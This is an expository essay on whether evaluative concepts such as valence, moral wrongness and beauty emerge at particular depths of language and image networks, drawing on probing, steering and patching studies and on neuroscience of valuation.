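# Do abstract evaluative concepts emerge at particular depths in neural networks?

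## Layers, evaluative concepts and four meanings of "emerge"

Neural networks process their input in a sequence of layers, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to find out which layer represents which property of the input. Some of these properties are evaluative. For example, a network may represent a film review as favourable, an act as wrong or an essay as badly written. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built sentence pairs for experiments on language models. One pair consists of "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Most readers would excuse the first lie and condemn the second, although both sentences use the verb "lied".

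The layer at which the moral status of that lie appears depends on what a researcher counts as appearing. A simple classifier might tell the two sentences apart at a very early layer, because one of them contains an unkind word. A stricter researcher would want a signal that depends on how "lied" and "protect" combine, or one that also works for a broken promise or a sentence in Spanish. An engineer who wants to change the model's verdict needs to find the layers where an intervention changes the output. These criteria can point to different depths in the same model.

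### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most of the evidence on language comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on the token itself. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it:

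h(l+1) = h(l) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position on entry to layer l, and the other two terms are what that layer's attention step and MLP add to it. The MLP's input is the vector after the attention step has been added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream, and the name is still used.

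The equation holds at every token position separately, so a location in a transformer has two coordinates, a layer and a position. In the usual kind of language model, attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones. The vector at "lied" therefore contains nothing about the younger brother at any depth, and the moral status of the sentence can only form at "protect" or later. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) points out that attention can also retrieve what a much earlier layer wrote at another token. Suppose a model computes the wrongness of the lie at the word "humiliate" in layer 5 and moves the result to the end of the sentence in layer 20. A researcher who examines only the last token would then wrongly report that the concept formed late. Reblitz-Richardson avoids this error by averaging the vectors of all tokens in the sentence, but the average keeps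 a trace of every word, including loaded ones.

### Why a concept stays readable after it forms

If one applies the update again and again from the embedding onwards, the result is a plain sum:

h(l) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], over all layers k before l

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the same sum. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that does not affect the argument here. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares the arrangement to a simple program in which each line sets some variables once and every later line can use them.

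The embedding h(0) is a term of the sum at every depth. If "humiliate" is an unpleasant word by itself, its unpleasantness enters the stream before the first layer and is still there at the last layer unless something in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues state the general rule that information persists until another layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints of deletion, for example in MLP neurons whose output points nearly opposite to the direction that activates them. So a concept that is readable at layer 10 may not be readable at layer 30.

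Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, traced how much each layer carries over from the one before. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to approximate a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set (h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their weights, almost all of them zero). Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable theme, such as a place name or words of praise. For features in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, the team looked for a close match in the residual stream one layer earlier and in the outputs of the current layer's attention step and MLP. A match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on, while a match only in the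 attention or MLP output suggests that the layer created it. After layer 18, about 70% of the way through the model, fewer new features appeared and most came from the layer before.

Because signals persist across layers, the common graph of classifier accuracy by layer is easy to misread. Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier at each layer of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Accuracy averaged about 0.95 and was high at every layer. A signal that arrives with the word "betrayed" and stays in the sum would produce this flat line. A concept that formed at layer 3 would produce nearly the same graph, with high accuracy from that layer on. A high plateau is therefore weak evidence of where a concept formed. The rise of the curve is better evidence, as is any fall.

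### Relative depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them need a common scale, such as relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, locate a general axis of judgment at layer 28 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a relative depth of 0.58. The sentence pairs with "protect" and "humiliate" become most readable in OLMo-2 1B from layer 8 of 16, a similar relative depth of 0.50.

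The scale is rough. One layer is 0.06 of the depth of a 16-layer model and 0.02 of a 48-layer model, and a result shifts by that amount depending on whether layers are counted from zero or one. Dividing by the number of layers also assumes that a deeper model spreads the same steps over more layers, which no theorem guarantees. The choice of which layer to report causes more confusion. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes the onset layer, where accuracy first reaches 0.6, from the peak layer, where it is highest. If accuracy rises slowly from layer to layer, the two can be half the network apart.

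### What makes a concept evaluative

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "The colour red" and "words of praise" both qualify. Here, an evaluative concept is one that places something on a scale from good to bad, such as sentiment, moral wrongness or quality. Valence is the positive or negative side of an evaluation or emotion. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) rates the valence of psychological questionnaire items from 1 (extremely negative or unpleasant) to 7 (extremely positive or pleasant). Its instructions add that 1 and 7 are opposite directions, so a score of 1 does not mean that valence is absent.

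Several properties, including intensity and social approval, can be mistaken for valence. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reproduces the instructions from Warriner and colleagues (2013), who had people rate words on one scale between happy and unhappy and on a separate scale between excited and calm. Panic and boredom are both unpleasant, but only panic is exciting. A classifier that has learned to separate furious reviews from lukewarm ones may therefore have learned excitement rather than valence. Social approval also differs from valence. As the questionnaire study notes, a private struggle can be unpleasant to live through and still put the person who admits to it in a neutral or sympathetic light.

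The confusion that matters most for moral concepts is between evaluation and topic. A table of theft statistics is about a moral matter but contains no moral judgment. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, lists in its subtitle three things an apparent moral signal might reflect: moral content, normative judgment, or mere cue words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the study measured the effect of each of the model's 512 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention steps, on pairs of moral sentences and on purely descriptive pairs. The average effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so the heads do more than react to any difference between two sentences. But the descriptive pairs lack both a moral subject and a moral judgment, so the ratio cannot show which of these the heads react to.

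"Abstract" is a looser term, which researchers tend to apply to a representation that persists when something concrete changes, such as the wording, subject matter, answer format or language. Abstraction is therefore a matter of degree. A direction that separates good from bad in both film and restaurant reviews is more abstract than the word "delicious", but it may still fail to identify lies and thefts as bad.

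### Probes, steering vectors and activation patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations at one layer and predicts a property of the input:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The researcher leaves the network itself unchanged and fits only the weights W and the constant b, using labelled examples; g turns the resulting score into a prediction. A separate probe at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. A still simpler method needs no fitting. One averages the activations for good examples, averages those for bad examples, and subtracts:

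v = mean(h | good) − mean(h | bad)

The vector v is a direction in activation space, and the product v·h measures how far a new input lies along it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) computes such differences of means at each layer for the moral foundations, which are categories of moral concern such as care, fairness and loyalty. It contrasts each foundation with the others, so the resulting directions distinguish kinds of moral concern rather than right from wrong.

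Probes and differences of means only observe. A steering vector changes the computation, by adding a multiple of a direction to the stream while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) extracted a good-news direction from small instruction-following models and added it while they processed neutral sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book. Venkatesh varied the strength α from −20 to 20 and measured the balance between likely next words such as "congratulations" and words such as "sorry". If this balance changes with α, later layers respond to the direction. That does not prove that the model had itself computed the concept by the layer where Venkatesh added the direction.

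Comparing layers is also difficult. Reblitz-Richardson found that the typical size of the activations in OLMo-2 1B grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a push of fixed length is much stronger relative to the existing activations in the early layers. A large enough push in any direction may also disturb the output. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that steering along the direction of a moral foundation moves the generated text toward that foundation in proportion to the steering strength. But it also reports no comparison with random directions, which makes the result suggestive at best.

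Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Venkatesh ran each model on a "clean" prompt, in which the writer has got into a PhD programme, and on a "corrupted" prompt, in which the writer has merely received an email about the programme. During the corrupted run, the clean activations then replaced the model's own at one layer. The effect of that layer is the change in a score M, here the same balance of positive and negative next words:

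effect(l) = M(corrupted run with clean activations at layer l) − M(corrupted run)

A large effect means that the copied activations carry the information that distinguishes the prompts. Everything after a layer depends only on the stream, so copying the whole stream at every token position would reproduce the clean output at any layer. A researcher therefore has to copy less, such as a single position or a single attention head, to locate anything.

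### Four tests

These instruments let us give "emerge" four separate meanings. A concept is *decodable* at a layer if a probe can read it there. This is the easiest test to pass, and most published curves report it. Its main weakness, which Barez and colleagues stress, is that a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Probes can also succeed by recognising single words.

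A concept is *contextual* if the reading follows the meaning when the words stay fixed. Few datasets keep the words completely fixed. The pairs with "protect" and "humiliate" keep the verb and change only one or two mild words, but even those words are a clue. To measure how much such clues help, we can use the lexical floor, which is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from the words alone, without their order or context. Chance is 0.50, and Reblitz-Richardson puts the floor at 0.63 for these pairs and at 0.86 for the pairs with "betrayed" and "greeted". An accuracy of 0.85 would therefore be good evidence of context for the first set of pairs but no evidence for the second.

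A concept is *general* if one direction works across formats, languages or domains. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements of value, such as the claim that abortion should be legal. In one format the model had to support or oppose each statement, and in another it had to rate it from 0 to 9. At every layer, they found the direction along which the activations varied most in each format. The two directions agreed best at layer 28, a relative depth of 0.58, with a correlation of 0.76. But each direction's match with the model's final decision kept improving with depth and levelled off only in the later layers. The layer where judgment depends least on the format is therefore earlier than the layers that best predict the answer.

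A concept is *causally used* if changing it changes the output. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report in *Decoded but Unused* that a probe can read the moral framing of an event in a base model, which has learned only to predict text, but that this framing has no causal effect on the model's judgment until instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. Models often hold the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues point out, so removing one copy may leave the output unchanged even if the model uses the concept.

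Passing one test does not imply passing another. If a model based its verdict on the word "humiliate" alone, that signal would be causally used but not contextual. A direction could also generalize across ten languages without influencing anything the model writes.

### Three candidate profiles

There are three broad hypotheses about where evaluation happens in a network. In a late hierarchy, the network processes surface properties first and evaluates near the end, an idea that comes from accounts of the brain in which perception precedes valuation. In a middle band, evaluation forms around the centre of the network, and the last layers turn it into a particular next word. In a fully distributed code, many layers contribute a little and none is special. The residual stream permits all three because it is a sum in which any of the terms can matter. The table lists what each hypothesis predicts.

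| Test | Late hierarchy | Middle band | Fully distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Accuracy stays low until the late layers, then rises | Accuracy rises before or around the middle, then holds or falls | Accuracy is similar at almost every layer |
| Contextual | The gain over the lexical floor appears late and is largest at the end | The gain is largest in the middle | The gain has no clear peak |
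| General | Directions from different tasks agree best in the last layers | Directions agree best in the middle and separate as the answer takes shape | Agreement hardly depends on depth |
| Causally used | Changing the concept matters only at late layers | Changing the concept matters most at middle layers | No single layer matters much, but many together do |

Some evidence suggests that concepts of any kind appear in a middle band of layers. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of depth. Earlier readings were noisy, and later ones collapsed toward the model's output. A band that wide would also include most of the layers predicted by the late hierarchy view, so studies can distinguish the two views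 only if they report where a curve turns.

Decodability is the weakest test for telling the columns apart, because a single loaded word can produce the same flat line as a distributed code. A contextual signal that peaked at depth 0.5 and then declined would count against a late hierarchy, and a steady climb to the final layer would count against a middle band. If copying one small part of the stream at a few neighbouring layers restored nearly the whole effect, a fully distributed code would be hard to defend. A concept may also fit different columns under different tests or with different sentences. In OLMo-2 1B, for example, the curve for "betrayed" and "greeted" is flat, while the curve for pairs like "protect" and "humiliate" peaks at layers 8 to 10 of 16.

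## What accounts drawn from the brain predict

The idea that evaluation comes late in a network draws on a familiar picture of the brain, in which early areas register edges and sounds, later areas recognise objects and words, and areas near the front evaluate all of these. Neuroscientists have several accounts of valuation, and only some fit this picture. The accounts also lead to different expectations about how deep in an artificial network evaluation should appear.

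### Value built from features

In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues tested the idea that the brain builds value in stages. Over four days, six people each viewed 1,000 paintings during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They saw each painting for three seconds, then rated it from 0 (not at all liked) to 3 (liked very much).

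The team modelled each person's liking as a weighted sum of features:

v(i) = Σ w(j) f(i,j), over all features j

Here v(i) is the value of painting i, f(i,j) is its score on feature j, and w(j) is the weight that this viewer gives to the feature. Software computed the low-level features, such as the average hue of the whole picture or of its largest segments. For the four high-level features, 13 people with experience in art judged whether each painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, cold or hot, and negative or positive in emotional tone. A viewer may love a painting with a negative tone, such as Munch's *The Scream*, so emotional tone is different from value. A viewer's weights stay the same for every painting, so the model can predict how much that viewer will like a new one.

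Along the ventral visual stream, which runs from the back of the brain toward the temporal lobes, high-level features became much more prominent relative to low-level ones. This shift did not continue in parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex, which carried both kinds of feature to a similar degree. The signal for liking was weaker in the visual areas than in these regions, and it was strongest in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline behind the forehead. While participants looked at a painting, activity there also rose and fell with activity in the feature-carrying parts of parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex, but with activity in almost none of the visual areas. The team acknowledges that this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show which region influences which. The study had only six participants, but each provided enough data to count as a separate replication, and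 the main pattern recurred across them.

The study also compared the brain with an image-recognition network that the team had adapted to predict ratings. Early visual areas matched the network's early layers, and higher visual areas matched its deeper ones. This order disappeared when the network had random weights. But parietal and prefrontal cortex matched all the layers about equally. The correspondence between network depth and brain hierarchy therefore does not extend to the region where value is strongest.

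For a network, the staged account seems to predict that features come early and value comes late. This holds less firmly for a linear probe. Suppose that a layer's activations h already contain all the features in linear form, so that f = Ah for some matrix A. Then

v = w·f = (wᵀA)h

and a probe can read the value at that layer even though the network has not yet added anything up. A weighted sum becomes decodable as soon as its parts are there. The staged account is therefore compatible with a decoding curve that rises early, and its late prediction applies mainly to the layers where the network uses the total.

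Iigaya and colleagues raise the same problem for the brain. Many earlier studies had found value signals even in sensory areas, and they suggest that some of these signals reflect precursor features. They propose changing the context of a picture so that its value changes while its features stay the same. An equivalent experiment on a language model would hold the words fixed while changing their context.

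*A clearing in the objectivity of aesthetics?* (Lee and Chikazoe, 2023) extends the ladder to the whole cortex using the principal gradient, the axis that accounts for most of the variation in how cortical regions connect at rest. This gradient runs from the separate sensory areas to the default mode network, a set of regions involved in thinking about oneself. Lee and Chikazoe propose training a network on one person's aesthetic ratings and checking whether its layers line up with positions along the gradient. They cite an early study of paintings that suggests they would.

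If value belongs at the top of the gradient, the brain's value regions should overlap with the default mode network. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 fMRI experiments and found considerable overlap in the central ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal posterior cingulate cortex. This partly supports placing value at the top. But the striatum also carries value signals, and a gradient across the cortex doesn't include it because it lies beneath the cortex.

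### One scale for different goods

According to common-currency theory, people can trade food against money and money against leisure because the brain places all these goods on one scale. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires this scale to be continuous and to carry magnitudes. A mechanism that records only which option is better, and not by how much, would not count as a common currency.

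Much of the evidence concerns the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Activity there grows with the expected value of many kinds of goods, from food to moral outcomes, and predicts how people trade one kind for another. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a review, describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which one ventromedial region tracked willingness to pay for snacks, trinkets and money. Even *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a critique of the theory, reports that activity in the posterior part of this region follows the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

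Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that reported an activation within 10 millimetres. Among the studies in which activity rose with value, the figure peaked at 42 percent in the left striatum and 23.5 percent in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These percentages measure agreement about location, not the strength of the response. The anterior insula responded more to both large rewards and large penalties. This U-shaped response suggests arousal or salience rather than value. Only parts of the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded mostly by becoming more active as value rose, both when people decided and when they received the outcome, and for both money and primary rewards such as juice.

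Another proposal is that the brain represents the value of abstract rewards further forward than that of basic ones. One experiment supports this: in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, money activated the anterior part and erotic pictures the posterior part. *Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (2013), a meta-analysis of 87 studies with 1,452 subjects, found that money, food and erotic rewards activate a shared network. It also found responses specific to money in the most anterior orbitofrontal cortex.

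Bartra and colleagues could not confirm the separation. Activations fell in their ventromedial region in 56 percent of the studies with money and 52 percent of those with primary rewards, and they could not tell from the coordinates within the region which kind of reward a study had used. Across the whole brain, money produced denser activations only in the striatum, perhaps because participants care more about money than about a squirt of juice. The two meta-analyses sorted the studies differently, and Bartra and colleagues also counted music, odours and attractive faces as primary rewards, which might have blurred a difference between money and food. They accept that separate representations may exist at a finer scale than fMRI can detect. Support for the gradient is still too mixed for a firm prediction about layers.

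It would also be hard to transfer to a language model. A person tastes juice and sees a banknote, so the two values start from different senses, whereas a language model receives both "juice" and "dollar" as tokens. One could still predict that the pleasantness of a dessert forms at an earlier layer than the unfairness of a tax. If it did, the reason might be that unfairness takes more words to establish.

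The idea of a common currency gives a clearer prediction. At some depth, the directions for different kinds of good should merge into one axis, and distances along that axis should match the trade-offs the model makes. This requires more than a shared boundary between good and bad. Bartra and colleagues describe valuation as an intermediate step, after a person has taken in the options and before they choose, so the prediction doesn't place the axis at the end of the network.

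Critics doubt that every good choice needs a value axis. Sripada discusses an argument by Hayden and Niv about policy gradients, a family of learning algorithms that make an action more likely when high rewards have followed it and less likely when low rewards have. In rock-paper-scissors, such a learner ends up choosing each move a third of the time. Hayden and Niv argue that these tendencies do not indicate what each move is worth. Sripada replies that the rewards that adjusted the tendencies already served as a common currency during learning. Both sides can be right about a trained network, because rewards may have shaped its weights on a single scale even though no layer carries that scale when the network runs. Failing to find a value axis would therefore be evidence against a common currency at the moment of decision, but it would leave open whether there was one during training.

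### Value attached to learned concepts

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and the striatum, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and reflexes that shape this learning.

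Innate circuits cannot be wired in advance to concepts a person has yet to learn. In the essay's example, a researcher makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist and feels ashamed. No gene encodes "admired scientist", yet the thought triggers an evolutionarily old, unpleasant signal. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link learned concepts to such signals. Each receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as an urge to cry. Connections that don't help with the prediction fade. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, and one of them predicts valence, roughly how rewarding a thought is.

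Two findings fit the theory. In the mouse brain, a disproportionate number of cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if detailed instructions evolved there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can evidently train on more than one kind of signal. But neither shows that Thought Assessors exist, and the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

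A Thought Assessor closely resembles a linear probe, since both learn to predict an outside signal from a network's activity. If Byrnes is right, a circuit outside the hierarchy of concepts attaches valence to whichever concepts predict reward. It can do so as soon as a concept is available, perhaps early for "snake" and much later for "betrayal", so valence does not emerge at a fixed depth. A language model trained only to predict text has no steering subsystem. Until further training supplies a reward, it could represent what people call wrong without having anything that makes this matter to its choices. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that moral framing affects a model's judgment only after instruction tuning, which is compatible with this account but could also be because base models are bad at answering questions.

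The essay mentions Beren Millidge as another researcher who connects this picture of the brain with AI alignment. One version of the picture gives language a much larger role, treating human values as concepts that people learn largely from what others say and associate with other concepts. Valence can spread through these associations, so that an idea people often mention alongside admired things comes to seem admirable. Rewards then tie some of these concepts to behaviour. A model that learns from human text should acquire many of the same associations by prediction alone, and its evaluative concepts should form at the same depth as other abstract meanings, with no separate stage for value. The model should also make a characteristic error, representing a neutral subject as bad because that subject often appears alongside bad things in the training text.

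### Early signals and constructed emotions

Some evaluation in the brain seems to happen before any hierarchy of processing stages could finish. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual structure in the midbrain, quickly detects motion, faces and threats. According to the *Asterisk* essay, it lets the steering subsystem react before the cortex has finished processing the scene. For example, a person can flinch from a stick before seeing that it isn't a snake.

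A language model has no innate detectors, but the embeddings of loaded words such as "humiliate" are a comparable early signal. If the comparison holds, early layers should carry a crude signal from single words, and later layers should carry one that takes the rest of the sentence into account and sometimes reverses the first. An ordinary probe might score well at both stages and miss the change between them. The phrase "not a disaster" would distinguish the two stages better than "a disaster", because the early signal should be wrongly negative.

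According to the theory of constructed emotion, associated with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the brain uses learned concepts and the situation to interpret general feelings, which vary in pleasantness and intensity, as emotions such as fear and anger. These emotions do not have dedicated circuits that a stimulus switches on. The same racing heart can become fear on a cliff and excitement at a concert. If something similar held in a network, general valence would be readable over a wide range of depths, while specific emotions would depend on context and appear later. The layer where "emotion" emerges would then depend on which of the two a researcher measured. The theory also allows expectations to influence earlier processing, which a strictly bottom-up account does not.

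### The last layers and the next word

All of these comparisons assume that we know which end of a network corresponds to which part of the brain. The first layers are easy enough, since they are closest to the input. The last layers depend on what the network has to produce. If an image network must output a beauty rating, its top holds the value itself, and a late peak is almost guaranteed. A language model must output the next token. Its final vector h(L), after normalisation, passes through a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

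scores = U h(L)

A language model gives the highest scores to the most likely next tokens. After "She lied to her parents to humiliate her younger brother", a likely next token is a full stop. The last layers have to predict that full stop, and information about the lie being wrong hardly helps with that prediction.

The architecture also gives a reason to expect evaluation before the final layers. At a later token, attention can retrieve what earlier layers computed at "humiliate", but not the output of the final layer, which is used only to predict the next token. If the model is to use its judgment of the lie two sentences later, it has to form that judgment some layers before the last.

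The top of a language model may therefore have more in common with the motor areas that prepare speech than with association cortex, where the brain combines information from different senses. Neuroscience places value before action. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* identifies the orbitofrontal cortex as the first stage of cortical processing that represents reward value. Its evidence includes devaluation experiments, in which a food loses its appeal after an animal or person has eaten enough of it, although the food has not changed. The brain can then use this value to decide what to do. If the order is perception, value and action, and the last layers correspond to action, then even a network that faithfully copied the brain's hierarchy would represent value somewhere in the middle.

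The analogy with motor cortex is imperfect because muscles carry out a sentence regardless of its meaning, while a language model's last layers choose among words that have meanings. If a researcher asks the model whether a lie was wrong, the next token is itself the evaluation. A strong signal in the last layers could then mean that the model evaluates the lie there, or that it did so earlier and is now preparing to output the result. To distinguish the two, researchers have to measure the model at a point in the text where the next token is not a verdict.

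### Language models and brain recordings

One can also look for the correspondence empirically, by asking which layers best predict brain activity. Researchers play stories to people in a scanner, run the same text through a language model and fit a regression from the model's activations to the brain's response. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses recordings of seven people who listened to autobiographical stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*. For each voxel, a small cube of the brain image, the method finds weights w that minimise

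‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the voxel's response over time, X holds the features of the words and λ penalises large weights. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so X includes four delayed copies of the features, covering about two to eight seconds. The researchers fit the weights on nine stories and then measure the correlation between predicted and actual responses on a tenth. Doing this separately for each layer of a model gives a curve of brain fit against depth.

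Alignment with the brain usually peaks in a language model's middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, traces this finding to Toneva and Wehbe and reports many replications. One study it covers found a different pattern across layers in Meta's LLaMA models and suggested their larger training set as a possible reason. The review interprets the usual middle peak as a sign that the first and last layers deal with matters specific to language, while the middle layers hold more conceptual information.

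*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) comes closer to abstract concepts. Its target regions respond to the same concept whether a person reads a sentence about it, sees a cloud of related words or looks at a picture. Middle layers were again typically the best predictors. The study also tested the average of the word embeddings, which ignores word order. The middle layers beat this baseline by more on sentences, where order matters, than on word clouds and pictures. The baseline plays much the same role as the lexical floor in a probing study, and the result suggests that the middle layers' advantage on sentences comes partly from combining words.

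Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, offer an explanation for why the middle layers fit the brain best. They propose that a model passes through two phases, the first of which composes words into richer representations. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activations vary, also tended to predict the brain best. They give initial evidence that this match comes from composition rather than from the model's skill at predicting the next word, which supports the view that the output layers serve a different function. They also found that the composition phase shrinks into fewer layers as training continues. The relative depth of a peak may therefore depend on how long a model has trained, so a difference between two models need not come from their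 architecture.

The table shows average correlations from *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) between a layer's intrinsic dimensionality and how well that layer predicts brain activity. The brain data come from one fMRI participant and from electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The averages include only voxels and electrodes that the models predict fairly well. OPT and Pythia are older families of open language models, and WavLM and Whisper are speech models.

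| Model | One fMRI participant | ECoG |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| OPT-13b | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| WavLM base | −0.32 | 0.02 |
| WavLM large | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Whisper large | 0.75 | 0.38 |

For most of the language models, the relationship is fairly strong but far from perfect. The smallest Pythia model is an outlier in the fMRI column. The speech models vary so much that one has the highest value in that column and another the lowest. The relationship is slightly stronger in some larger models, but the ECoG values for OPT and Pythia both fall again at the largest size. The measure is related to how closely layers resemble the brain, but not strongly enough to identify a particular layer with confidence.

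These results concern meaning in general, and evaluation may not follow the same pattern. Valence may need only a single direction, so a layer can vary in many ways without valence being one of the prominent ones. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment* also reports results for the whole brain and for language-related areas such as the angular gyrus and the lateral temporal cortex, whereas the value signals in the studies of paintings and money were strongest in the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. A middle-layer match with language areas still makes it less plausible that a language model's most abstract content sits at the top, which weakens the main reason for expecting a late peak. Locating evaluation itself would require fitting the layers to medial prefrontal activity while listeners rated how good or bad each event in a story was, and controlling for the words that described it.

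## Beauty and emotional tone in image-recognition networks

Convolutional networks are the closest artificial match to the brain's visual hierarchy. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the previous layer and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Later layers draw on larger patches of the image and more complex patterns. Early filters mostly respond to edges and colours, and later ones to objects and scenes. This is consistent with the match that Iigaya and colleagues found between network layers and the brain's visual areas.

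Most of the networks in studies of beauty were trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, without any ratings of beauty or emotion. If the late layers of such a network predict how much people like a picture, it can't be because the network was trained to output ratings.

### Preferences for art

Before their brain imaging study, Iigaya and colleagues published a behavioural study of taste in art (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2021). People in the laboratory and online rated how much they liked works of art on a four-point scale. A weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as hue, contrast and the presence of people, predicted these ratings. The team then adapted an ImageNet network to predict the ratings directly from the image. According to Zhang and Kreiman's commentary, *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, this adaptation changed only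 the last fully connected layers, so the convolutional layers kept the weights they had learned for object recognition.

The team next tried to read each hand-chosen feature from each layer. Average hue and saturation were harder to read from deeper layers, while concreteness and dynamics (whether a painting seems still or in motion) were easier, as were a few low-level features that take more computation. Nobody had trained the network on any of these features.

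The higher layers also predicted liking better. This result is not very informative for the last layers, because the team had trained them on ratings, so the order of the features is better evidence. Emotional tone was not among the features that best accounted for liking, so its depth profile may be a poor guide to the profile for beauty.

### Twelve collections of images

Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies (2023), in *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality*, used VGG19, a network with 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, without adapting it to ratings. They ran 500 images from each of twelve collections through the network. They reduced each convolutional layer to its 20 principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and fitted a linear regression to predict the ratings from these components. For comparison, they computed 20 hand-made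 statistics for each image, such as contrast, saturation and symmetry.

The table shows adjusted R², the share of the variance in ratings that a regression explains, corrected for the number of predictors. Two collections have two sets of ratings each.

| Ratings | Images | Best layer | R² at best layer | R² at layer 16 | R² of statistics | R² of statistics plus layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
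| JenAesthetics, aesthetic quality | Paintings | 13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| JenAesthetics, beauty | Paintings | 13 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| VAPS | Paintings | 14 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| WikiEmotions | Paintings | 13 and 14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| ArtPics | AI-generated | 12 and 13 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| AADB | Photographs | 13 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| AROD | Photographs | 15 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
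| Flickr-AES | Photographs | 13 and 14 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| HiddenBeauty | Photographs | 13 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| AVA | Photographs | 15 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| EVA, aesthetic quality | Photographs | 12 and 13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| EVA, photo contest scores | Photographs | 16 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| OASIS | Photographs | 14 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
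| Photo.net | Photographs | 11 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
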